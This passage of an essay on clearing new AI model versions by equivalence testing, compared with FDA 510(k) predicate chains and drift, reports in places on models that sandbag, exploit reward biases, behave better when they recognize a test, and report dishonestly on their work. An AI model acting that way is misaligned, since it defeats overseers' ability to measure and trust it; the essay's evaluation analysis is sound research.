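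*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes that companies building on a model keep a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and rerun it whenever the model or its prompts change. The new text doesn't have to match the old, but a weakened refusal or a new factual error counts as a failure. This is a good way to catch old problems that come back, but it is less likely to find new ones.

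An external study for the European Commission's research centre considered which comparison a regulator should use. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, were asking when a modified model should count as a new one under the AI Act. Individual answers can be compared with a measure called CAPA,

$\kappa = \dfrac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$,

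where $c_{obs}$ is how much two models agree and $c_{exp}$ is how much they would agree by chance, given their accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare capability profiles by adding up the differences across several broad abilities, which better reflects a model's general behavior. They leave the threshold to policymakers.

A single total counts a gain in ability the same as a loss, and small changes elsewhere can mask a large change in one dangerous skill. Both are problems for clearance, and separate one-sided tests for each risk avoid them. Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave measuring propensities to future work.

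### Statistical tests of a model's output

Researchers have also built tests for whether two services are running the same model at all. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect answers from each service to the same prompts and compare the two sets. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of prompts and answers from the two services, the hypotheses are

$H_0: P = Q$ against $H_1: P \ne Q$.

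The test counts the positions at which pairs of answers match. If answers from the same service match each other more than answers from different services do, the services are probably running different models. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compression or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

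Newer methods are much more sensitive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes sending a model the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities it gives to possible next words or word fragments, which can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. On 290 slightly altered models, this method scored 0.915 and Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents. The researchers followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two companies replied to their questions, but neither would give details.

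Many services don't reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses prompts for which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that even a tiny change in the weights changes which one it tends to give. The method needs only the model's ordinary output and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only the output.

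These tests are poorly suited to showing that a new version is safe to clear. They start from the assumption that the models are identical, so failing to find a difference is weak evidence, like any other non-significant result. A new version would also nearly always fail, because any retraining changes the output. The size of the difference is a poor guide to risk too. A hidden behavior triggered by one prompt in a million would make almost no difference, far less than a new writing style would.

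They are better suited to checking that a developer is still selling the cleared version. *DiFR* (2025) describes a stronger check for a regulator that holds the cleared weights. The regulator takes one answer from the service and about 100 from its trusted copy, then ranks the service's answer among them by how likely each one is under the trusted copy. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts. A dishonest developer could still try to recognize the test prompts and send them to the cleared version, so the regulator would want to vary the prompts and hide their source. An alert would show that something had changed but wouldn't identify the change.

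### Automated audits of behavior

Benchmarks mostly consist of fixed questions. In an automated audit, one AI model instead holds a long conversation with the model being tested and tries to draw out bad behavior. It plays the user and often simulates the tools and setting too. Another model usually scores the transcript. Anthropic used this kind of audit to compare Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.

An audit can test situations that no fixed benchmark contains, but it is harder to turn into an equivalence test. Two conversations that begin the same way soon diverge, so pairing the two versions' results saves fewer trials than it does on benchmarks. The auditing and scoring models must also stay the same for both versions. A developer that upgrades the scoring model between releases has to rescore the old transcripts, and preferably rerun the old model as well.

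*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes two exercises in which auditors missed problems that researchers had planted. In one, the model had been trained to exploit 52 hidden biases in its reward system, and some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. In the other, auditors examined five models, two of which were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly.

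These tests used human-led audits to look for problems that had been hidden on purpose, so ordinary side effects of training may be easier to find. But Kocher and colleagues think automated tools share the main difficulty, which is choosing the right scenarios to test. An audit that finds no difference between two versions is therefore useful evidence about the scenarios it tried, and weaker evidence about everything else.

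### Comparing the insides of two models

*Model diffing* is the search for what training has changed inside a model, without first guessing how its behavior might differ. In one of the simplest methods, Kocher and colleagues run both versions on ordinary web text and record which words the new version is more likely to produce next. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may be more likely to produce "cake" even in a passage about something else. The words whose probability rises most often are clues to what the model learned.

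On models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. That is impressive for a method that isn't given specific biases to look for, but it missed the rest. The method requires the model's raw scores for each possible next word, and both versions must divide text into the same units.

Another method uses a *crosscoder*, a small network trained to describe the internal activity of two models with one shared list of features. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions post-trained in different ways. A feature that matters in one version but hardly at all in the other may point to something new. Ordinary crosscoders can miss subtle changes, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a modified design meant to detect the small internal shifts that fine-tuning causes between versions with the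 same architecture.

Tests of this kind can be too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on one narrow subject leaves obvious traces. When developers mix in unrelated data, as they would for a real product, the traces become fainter and some methods do worse. A new version may also come from a new pretraining run, and then its internal features don't line up with the old model's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models of different designs, such as Llama and Qwen, which suggests this problem is solvable. However, most of the models it used have only about 8 billion weights.

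No diffing method yet provides an error rate for the claim that nothing dangerous has changed. A regulator could still use diffing to decide which behaviors to test. For example, if the new version is more inclined to use words about concealment, testers should test for deception before translation.

### Getting the most out of both versions

All of these methods can produce errors that more trials won't fix. One source of error is incomplete *elicitation*, when testers don't bring out everything a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a puzzle benchmark nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. A comparison can be badly wrong if testers find the right settings for only one version.

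Suppose the reference model can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks and the new version can complete 50%. The testers have had months to learn how to get the best from the reference model. They have had the new version for a week and bring out only 70% of its ability, so they measure 35%. The new version will look less dangerous than the reference model, and repeating the test will only make the testers more confident in the wrong answer.

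Testing both versions in the same harness is fair only if the harness suits both. It is better to give testers a similar amount of time to improve the harness for each version, then compare the best results. Because people have usually spent less time working with the new version, the regulator could also narrow the margin to allow for abilities the testers may have missed.

### Models that recognize a test

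A model may also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. They also found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested.

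If a new version recognizes tests more often than the old one, test results can hide a real decline in safety. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, and otherwise misbehaves 1% of the time. If it recognizes 2% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.98%. If a later version recognizes 20.6% of tests and is otherwise the same, they will measure 0.79%, an apparent improvement of nearly a fifth. The later version's failure rate outside tests could therefore rise to 1.23%, and it would still look as safe as the earlier version.

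The real effect could be smaller, since a model that mentions being tested doesn't always change its behavior, or larger, since a model may recognize tests without mentioning them. Testers should at least report how often each version mentions being tested. If the rates differ a lot, a result of "no worse" needs support from tests that are harder to recognize, such as ones built from real users' requests.

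### Scoring the same work differently

A model's score also depends on how the tester counts its answers. Singh changed the filter that picks out a model's final answer on a set of math problems, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on exactly the same output.

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that this can happen with a frontier model. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on scoring choices. METR didn't consider the figures robust. A regulator could find a successor with a 50-hour time horizon much more capable than Sol or clearly less capable, depending on which figure it used.

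A regulator can prevent some of this by fixing the scoring rules before anyone sees the results and applying them to both versions. But the same rule can affect the versions differently. If the new version more often finds loopholes that let it pass without doing the task, counting those passes as successes will make it look more capable than counting them as failures. When reasonable rules give different results, the new version should have to pass under each of them.

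### What a developer could show today

A developer could already show that a new version's average score on a large automated benchmark is within a point or two of the old one's. With a few thousand prompts per measure, it could also show that a failure rate of about 1% has not risen to 1.5%. Both results would hold only for the prompts, harness and scoring rule used. For short answers that a computer can score, a developer could probably also test for increases in failures that happen 0.1% of the time.

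Comparing two versions on benchmarks is more useful for some risks than for others. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, considers tests for cybersecurity fairly mature and tests for harmful manipulation still at an early stage. He also warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen harms. A developer could therefore make a reasonable case that a new version is no better than the old one at a defined set of hacking tasks, but would have a much weaker case that it is no more manipulative.

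Testing for rare failures in long tasks is mostly impractical because it takes too many trials. The same is true of closely comparing how much two versions help human volunteers. If about half the volunteers succeed with either version, showing that the new one doesn't raise the success rate by 10 percentage points takes about 310 people per version. Loss of control is even harder to test for, because the behavior is rare and a model that recognizes the test may hide it.

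A strict test would also reject many harmless updates at first. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a small public set of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time, because there was too little data to show that any new one was safe enough. They don't claim it would work well for large language models. A regulator needn't ban an update that fails the test. Customers could keep using the old version while the developer collects more data or goes through a full reassessment.

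## What chains of device clearances show

Each model version that passes an equivalence test could become the reference model for the next. The FDA has allowed chains like this for medical devices since 1976. Researchers have traced some of these chains and counted the recalls among their devices.

*Beyond the Black Box*, a 2024 preprint on AI in radiology by Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, traces a short chain that went from breast cancer to heart disease in two steps. It starts with QuantX, a program that helps doctors diagnose suspicious breast lesions. QuantX had no predicate, so the FDA authorized it in 2017 through the De Novo route. Koios DS for Breast, which analyzes breast ultrasound images, then used QuantX as its predicate. EchoGo Pro, which also analyzes ultrasound images but looks for coronary artery disease, used Koios as its predicate.

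*Predicate creep* is the growing difference between new devices and their distant ancestors when reviewers compare each new device only with a recent predecessor. If B is similar to A and C is similar to B, C can still be quite different from A. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, point out that nobody could improve a device without some creep, and that a device very unlike its ancestors may still be safe. The danger, however, is that the last solid evidence of safety may concern a distant ancestor.

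### How a chain drifts

Critics of the 510(k) use the term for several problems, which have different causes and need different remedies.

The basic problem is that reviewers compare a new device only with its immediate predicate. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) identified 141 devices that served as main predicates for AI devices cleared in 2024. Of these, 137 had themselves gone through a 510(k), and only four had come through De Novo. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years.

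Over many clearances, devices can become very different from their early predicates. Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, and found 50 devices, including a surgical sponge, in 15 of the FDA's product categories. In one branch, instruments that destroy tissue by freezing it were predicates for instruments that cut and seal tissue with electricity, which were then predicates for the robots.

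A maker can also combine features from several predicates. Kim (2026) reports in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that the DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, had six immediate predicates, none of which had all its features. Because its parts came from devices that people considered safe, it went on sale without a clinical trial of the combination. It shed particles inside patients, and the maker had to recall it. The FDA's ban on split predicates wouldn't stop every such case, because a maker may still cite several predicates with the same intended use. Lefkovich and Rothenberg found that most of the big technical leaps in the da Vinci's ancestry came from combining predicates this way. They also suggest that a company could get an intermediate "step" device cleared just to use it as a predicate, though they don't show that anyone has.

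A recall doesn't disqualify a device as a predicate, so a maker can get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one with a known, serious fault.

Finally, the use can widen, as it did between QuantX and EchoGo Pro. Youssef and colleagues found a similar jump in the descendants of OsteoDetect, a program that finds bone fractures. It was a predicate for Transpara, which finds breast lesions and became the most popular predicate for later programs of that kind. But of the 98 programs in the study, the 73 that only flag urgent cases or mark possible abnormalities did the same kind of job as their ancestors. All the mismatches were among the 25 that also help with diagnosis.

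### Two studies of recalls

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) studied 156 510(k)-cleared devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious and cover products that could well cause grave harm or death, although Class I *devices* are among the least risky. The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those devices (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

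That figure describes only recalled devices, so the researchers also compared devices whose predicates had a Class I recall with devices descended from matched predicates. The descendants of recalled devices were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

This is a large increase in a small risk. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, put the chance of a Class I recall within nine years at 0.9% for devices cleared by 510(k). Even at several times that rate, most descendants of recalled devices would never have a serious recall. The FDA made much the same argument when the study came out, according to Herper (2023) in *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*. It compared fewer than 150 recalls in five years with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway.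 But this comparison understates the risk, because the 120,000 apparently includes decades of clearances, while the recalls cover only five years.

A team led by Alexander Everhart took a much broader sample. It used software to extract the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA had cleared between 2003 and 2018, and counted Class I recalls and the less serious Class II recalls up to the end of 2020. Makers had recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%. The team then estimated how the probability of a recall varied with the choice of predicates:

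| Feature of the submission | Difference in recall probability |
|---|---|
| three or more predicates with ongoing recalls, compared with none | 9.3 percentage points higher |
| more predicates (by one standard deviation) | 1.25 points higher |
| an older newest predicate (by one standard deviation) | 0.78 points lower |

The first result has a wide confidence interval, from 2.8 to 15.8 points, and under 1% of devices cited that many recalled predicates. The second fits the worry about combinations, but the effect is modest. The third counts against the complaint that predicates are too old. In 2018, the FDA said it intended to publish a list of devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, but in Everhart's data, the makers who relied on recent predicates had more recalls, perhaps because an older predicate's faults have had more time to appear.

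### Chains of AI devices

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) found in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* that more than a third of the AI devices the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 had a predicate without AI. Almarie and colleagues found that about the same share of the predicates used in 2024 had no AI. In radiology, the AI's task also often changed from one device to the next. Kim gives the example of WRDensity, a 2020 program that uses AI to estimate breast density. Its chain of predicates runs back through older products without AI to 1991, where the FDA's records of the chain stop.

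Comparing a trained network with an older program may show that both do the same job, but the older program's record is a poor guide to how the network will fail. Kim argues that similar design is no evidence of similar behavior even between two AI systems. In one experiment he cites, four networks with the same design started from different random weights and learned partly different features. In another, researchers repeatedly retrained an early language model called BERT, resetting only its last layer at random each time, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

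These experiments are a good reason not to treat a shared architecture as proof of equivalence. They are a weaker objection to the pathway as a whole, because a reviewer can ask for test results. Kim overstates the problem by describing the 510(k) as having no testing requirements, but the tests seldom measure what happens to patients. *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Clinical Research News, 2026) reports that, of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorized, researchers found only three whose makers had tested whether they improved patients' health. If neither a new device nor its predicate has had such a test, there may be no evidence about patients anywhere in the chain.

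*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance.

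*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in June 2026, points to the same conclusion, but the numbers are small. Makers had recalled 17 of the 218 devices without clinical performance studies, or 7.8%. An earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found an overall recall rate of 4.8% among 903 devices.

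These results are about missing evidence, not creep, because how well a device was tested doesn't determine how much it differs from its predicate. Muehlematter and colleagues also found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI part of a device. The case that drift along chains has made AI devices less safe therefore depends mostly on examples and on how plausible the mechanisms are.

### What recalls can't show

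Recalls are a rough measure of harm and can't establish its cause. A pump descended from a recalled pump may fail because it inherited a bad design, or because pumps of that kind are hard to make. Matching devices, as Kadakia and colleagues did, reduces this problem but can't remove it. In Lee's study, publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. Another possibility is that their products have more users, who notice more faults.

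Counting recalls can make full approval look worse than clearance. Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as devices with a 510(k), and 7.3 times as likely to have a Class I recall. The FDA requires approval for the riskiest devices, such as implanted defibrillators, and a fault in one of those is more likely to be serious, so the difference surely doesn't mean that approval made devices more dangerous.

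The same caution applies to older criticism of the 510(k). The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, were of devices cleared by 510(k). That is less than the pathway's share of reviewed devices, which is about 98%.

Full approval doesn't guarantee safety either. Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023, and found that most features of the devices and their premarket studies were not significantly associated with later recalls. They concluded that monitoring after release is critical, as quoted in RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*.

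Recall counts leave out some faults. Lee and colleagues had to exclude software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, and software makers can fix many faults with such updates. Recent products have also had less time to fail, which *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives as a possible reason why devices cleared from 2020 to 2023 appear to have fewer recalls.

Recall studies don't measure the benefits of faster access. Among the AI devices of 2024, the median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo, so some patients presumably gained from having a useful device seven months sooner. A regulator would also need to count those patients to judge whether the pathway did more good than harm.

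### The 2011 verdict and later reforms

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the government on health, to review the 510(k) pathway. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that the pathway was not designed to establish whether devices are safe and effective, and could not be adjusted to do so as long as the law required only substantial equivalence. The institute did not conclude that the devices on the market were unsafe, but it recommended that the FDA put its effort into a new system that would combine review before sale with monitoring afterwards, rather than into repairing the old one.

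The 510(k) pathway survived, and it has serious defenders. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who worked with Everhart on the recall study, said that it "energizes innovation and competition" and that more guidance on certain kinds of submission could make it safer (quoted in Medical Xpress, *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls*, 2023). Lefkovich and Rothenberg point to the da Vinci, which had been on sale for over 15 years without what they call a major recall, although they list 24 Class II recalls for the Si model alone.

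The FDA has tried to steer makers toward better predicates. Besides banning split predicates, it issued three draft guidances on the 510(k) in 2023, including one on choosing a predicate, as MedTech Dive reported. That draft encouraged makers to choose predicates that perform at least as well as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Guidance isn't binding, so a maker can still choose a recalled predicate if the law allows it.

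Joseph Ross, who worked on Kadakia's study, told Medical Xpress (2023) that closing this loophole would take an act of Congress. Representative Edward Markey proposed a bill to close it in 2012, after recalls of transvaginal mesh that had harmed thousands of women, but the bill failed.

### Would AI models drift in the same way?

The recall figures, such as the risk ratio of 6.4 for descendants of recalled devices, can't be used to estimate the risk for descendants of a faulty AI model. An AI regulator also couldn't expect to build up similar statistics soon. *RecallRisk-BERT* (2026) describes earlier work that used the predicate networks of 45,398 devices to predict recalls, while an AI regulator might have a few dozen frontier versions to learn from in a year. The ways in which a chain drifts might still apply to AI models, though each works somewhat differently for them.

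If a regulator compares each version only with the last, AI models will probably drift faster than devices. If a new version arrived every three months, as Fable 5.1 did, a chain would go through almost nine versions in the 2.2 years that separate a typical AI device from its predicate. AI models would also drift in a more consistent direction, because developers are trying to make each version more capable, whereas device makers change materials and shapes for many reasons. Some of the models' new abilities will be hazardous.

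But an AI regulator could prevent this creep much more easily than the FDA can, by retesting the original reference model each time. Each new version would then have to be close to a model that somebody actually assessed, as well as to its immediate predecessor. On one reading, the European clause on similarly safe models seems to require something like this. So the prediction of creep holds only for schemes that let a cleared version replace the original as the standard of comparison. However, if new versions must stay close to the original, most new flagship models will be too capable to pass after a few generations.

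Better records should also help, because device chains run through many companies and the public files contain little information. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) found no public clinical data for any of 11 surgical meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Records for AI devices are not much better. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 519 summaries and found that only 8.3% gave evidence of traceability, such as records of where the data and model came from.

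A frontier developer usually holds the weights, training records and test results for its whole series, so it can trace a fault back through earlier versions as no surgical mesh maker can. A regulator could do the same only if the developer had to hand over those records.

Combining parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous, even with good records. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, much as the hip implant combined features from devices with good reputations. A regulator that cleared weights, safeguards and harnesses separately, each against its own reference, would risk the same kind of failure. This prediction from device clearances applies almost unchanged to AI models, and the remedy is to test the finished combination.

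"Step" devices would be easier to produce in AI than in medicine. A developer saves copies of a model during training, so it could release one that is halfway between the old version and the new one, get it cleared, and use it as the reference for clearing the new version. This would not help if the reference were fixed, because the new version would still be compared with the original.

An unsafe reference could do more damage in AI than in medical devices, because successive versions from one developer often share a base model, training data and safeguards, and so are likely to share faults. GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both reported less honestly on their work than GPT-6 Astra did, which is consistent with an inherited fault, though post-training could also have produced it afresh. For AI, the lesson of the recall studies is mostly about the rule for which products can serve as references.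 An AI regulator could bar withdrawn or discredited models from the start, without having to ask a legislature to close the gap decades later.

Widening use is the pattern that differs most between devices and AI models. EchoGo Pro needed a new clearance to go from breasts to hearts, but a general-purpose model can already answer questions about both, so it has no narrow intended use to widen. Its use widens instead when more people may use it, it gets more tools, or its safeguards allow more requests. For example, Anthropic loosened the safeguards for Fable 5.1.

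Performance can change when a model moves to a new setting, even if the weights stay the same. Kim cites a review of 86 radiology systems in which 70 were less accurate on data from outside their original training and validation sets, a few of them by more than 20%. A frontier developer might release a model to vetted researchers, then release it to all customers, and then connect it to customers' email and bank accounts. Each step could seem small, and comparing the weights would not reveal any of them. A regulator would need to keep a record of who could do what with each version, and compare current conditions with those in the original assessment, to notice this drift.

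## How small permitted changes add up

Predicate creep can happen even if every comparison in a chain is correct. If each version may differ from the one before by up to a margin $\epsilon$, then after $n$ versions all a regulator knows is that

$|q_n - q_0| \le n\epsilon$,

where $q_0$ is the original's score on some measure and $q_n$ is the latest version's. The limit grows with every release, and a chain reaches it if all the changes are as large as the margin allows and go in the same direction.

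Suppose a reference model complies with 1% of dangerous requests, and each new version's rate may be up to half a percentage point higher than its predecessor's. After ten versions, the rate could be 6%. If the permitted increase is instead half of the predecessor's rate, which sounds just as modest, the rate after ten versions could be 58%, because the permitted increase grows with the rate.

These are worst cases. If changes go up and down at random, they partly cancel, and the typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of $n$. After 16 changes of size $\epsilon$, it is about $4\epsilon$ rather than $16\epsilon$.

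Strict tests also slow the drift. Suppose a test has just enough trials that a version no worse than the one it is compared with passes 80% of the time. A version that is worse by half the margin then passes only about a third of the time. With four times as many trials, that worse version also passes about 80% of the time, because the tester can now show that its loss is within the margin. Better testing can therefore speed up this kind of drift, unless the regulator narrows the margin as the data improve.

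### Bio-creep in drug trials

Statisticians call this problem *bio-creep* when it occurs in drug trials. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, describes a chain in which one trial compares drug B with drug A and a later one compares drug C only with B. Doctors then assume that C keeps most of the advantage A showed over a placebo, but no trial has tested this.

The same can happen with devices. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of creep when makers test new stents or valves only against the previous generation. Many trials comparing products from different makers had very wide margins, even though the new product offered no clear benefit to make up for any loss.

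Losses permitted under different rules can also add up. In an example from *Licensing of Generic Medicines*, a new drug is slightly less effective than the old one but passes a non-inferiority trial. A generic copy of the new drug then delivers slightly less of the active ingredient to the body, within the range regulators accept for copies. Neither rule limits the combined loss. An AI developer could likewise clear a new version on its benchmark scores and then sell a compressed copy tested only for similarity to that version.

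Anything that makes two treatments look more alike than they are makes creep more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment during a trial, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from the intended 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. AI products can blur a comparison similarly. Anthropic's Fable 5 passed some sensitive queries to an older model. If two versions passed the same queries to that older model, testers would partly be comparing the older model with itself.

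It is less clear how much bio-creep has happened. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the average estimate favored the new treatment. They concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

A later study was less reassuring. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) used the margins and sample sizes of 174 trials to simulate how often a treatment that passed would be worse than the standard one. When they assumed that 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse, an average of 52% of those that passed were still worse. When they assumed that half were worse, the share was 36%.

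The two studies are compatible, because the first looked at the treatments that companies tested and the second at how well the margins would protect patients against bad ones. Whether a chain drifts depends on what developers submit as well as on the test. AI developers generally don't want their safeguards to get worse, so losses there may often be accidental and partly offset by gains. But they do want their models to get better at programming and long tasks, which also helps with hacking, so a regulator should probably expect hazardous capabilities to drift upward.

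### Comparing with the first version, the latest or all of them

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated what happens when a maker keeps updating a diagnostic program under different approval rules. They judged each version by its *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it correctly flags, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears.

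An update from version $f$ to version $f'$ is acceptable if

$q_k(f') \ge q_k(f) - \epsilon_k$ for every measure $k$, and $q_k(f') > q_k(f)$ for at least one,

where $q_k$ is a version's true performance on measure $k$ and $\epsilon_k$ is the margin. The update may lose a little on one measure if it gains on another. This is sensible for a single update, since a program that misses fewer tumors may be worth a few more false alarms. In the simulations, the margin was 0.05 for both measures.

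The researchers considered two simple policies. Under *Reset*, an update has to be acceptable compared with the latest approved version. Under *Baseline*, it has to be acceptable compared with the first. Both test each update at a 5% error rate, however many updates the maker proposes.

They also designed two policies that compare an update with every version approved so far. The test starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failure. Because the update must pass every comparison, the policy doesn't have to divide the permitted error rate among them. It does have to divide it among successive proposals. If $\alpha_t$ is the error rate for the proposal in round $t$, the policy called BAC (for "bad approval count") requires

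$\sum_{t \in \text{window}} \alpha_t \le \alpha$,

where a bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. The simulations used a total $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a window of 15 rounds. Spread evenly, that allows an error rate of about 1.3% per proposal. As old tests leave the window, their share of the budget becomes available again.

The other policy, BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), also gives the maker more of this budget whenever it shows that a version is better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues tied the reward to these improvements rather than to approvals because a maker could easily inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions, each acceptable compared with the other.

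### Two cases that defeat the simple policies

In one simulation, the maker proposed updates that gradually made the model worse. Each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, alternating between the two. Every pair of updates therefore lowered both measures by 0.0125. Each update satisfied the rule when compared with the one before, but after eight updates both measures had fallen by 0.05, the entire margin.

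A perfectly accurate comparison with the first version would have rejected the second update, which is not better than the original in any way, but Reset never makes that comparison. Over 200 rounds it approved about nine updates on average, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, which means the program would have missed 73 more of every 1,000 sick patients than when it started.

In another simulation, the proposed updates got better for 15 rounds, then alternately worse and better in stretches of ten rounds. Baseline did worst of the policies that test updates. Once the program had become much better than the original, Baseline could approve a poor update that undid most of the gain. It approved more than 40 versions in 100 rounds, including many that were worse than the ones they replaced.

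| Policy | Compares an update with | Final sensitivity when proposals kept getting worse | Average sensitivity when proposals rose and fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | nothing (never updates) | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Baseline | the first version | 0.779 | 0.766 |
| Reset | the latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.791 |
| BAC | every approved version | 0.778 | 0.787 |
| BABR | every approved version | 0.777 | 0.787 |

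Neither simple policy was reliable, while BAC and BABR came close to the best result in both cases. But they were slower to approve good updates, so patients would have waited longer for a better program. When each proposal was 4 percentage points better than the version in use, their average sensitivity over the run was 1 to 2 points lower than under Reset.

For a frontier model, the right comparison depends on the measure. To check whether a model has become better at hacking, the regulator should compare it with the version that assessors accepted, since a capability that falls and then returns to its old level is no worse than what they accepted. For safeguards, comparing only with the original would repeat Baseline's mistake. Suppose the share of dangerous requests a model refuses rises from 90% to 99% over several releases. If an update lowers it to 91%, the model still refuses more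 than the original did, but by then it may be able to give much more help with the requests it doesn't refuse.

### When conditions change

BAC's guarantee holds only if the program's patients and their data stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated conditions in which an update could look better at certain moments even though it was worse on average. BAC then ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating.

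In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) found that no fixed policy for approving updates did best everywhere. Repeated testing worked well in stable conditions but badly when conditions shifted after each approval, while the reverse was true of a more cautious policy.

Never updating a model isn't safe either. Feng trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care and didn't update it as the data changed. Over ten years, its error score rose from 0.08 to 0.10. A model that predicted star ratings from the text of Yelp reviews got worse faster, and its average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars.

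Her solution runs several approval policies at once and gives more weight to those that have recently done well. After each round, the weight $w_j$ of policy $j$ becomes proportional to

$w_j e^{-\lambda L_j}$,

where $L_j$ is the policy's latest error and $\lambda$ controls how fast the weights change. One of the policies always *abstains*, which means that it declines to make a prediction and accepts a fixed cost $\delta$ instead. A hospital might abstain by sending the patient to a human expert.

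Because the system can always abstain, Feng could prove that its average risk stays below $\delta + \epsilon$ if conditions change gradually enough. This limit is absolute, whereas earlier methods guaranteed only that a system would do nearly as well as the best available sequence of updates, which might itself be bad. On the intensive-care data, most updates were good, so the system gradually moved toward approving everything.

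An AI developer could abstain by refusing a request or passing it to an older model. But Feng's method needs the correct answers for a new sample of cases in every round. A hospital can supply them because it eventually learns which patients died, but a regulator can't wait for catastrophes to find out which model versions cause them.

### A chain of OpenAI models

Epoch AI's capability index shows how quickly permitted steps can add up. Suppose a regulator cleared any new version that scored no more than 3.5 points above its reference model. No regulator uses such a rule, and a general index is a poor measure of danger, but it is enough for this example, which only requires a way to measure the steps.

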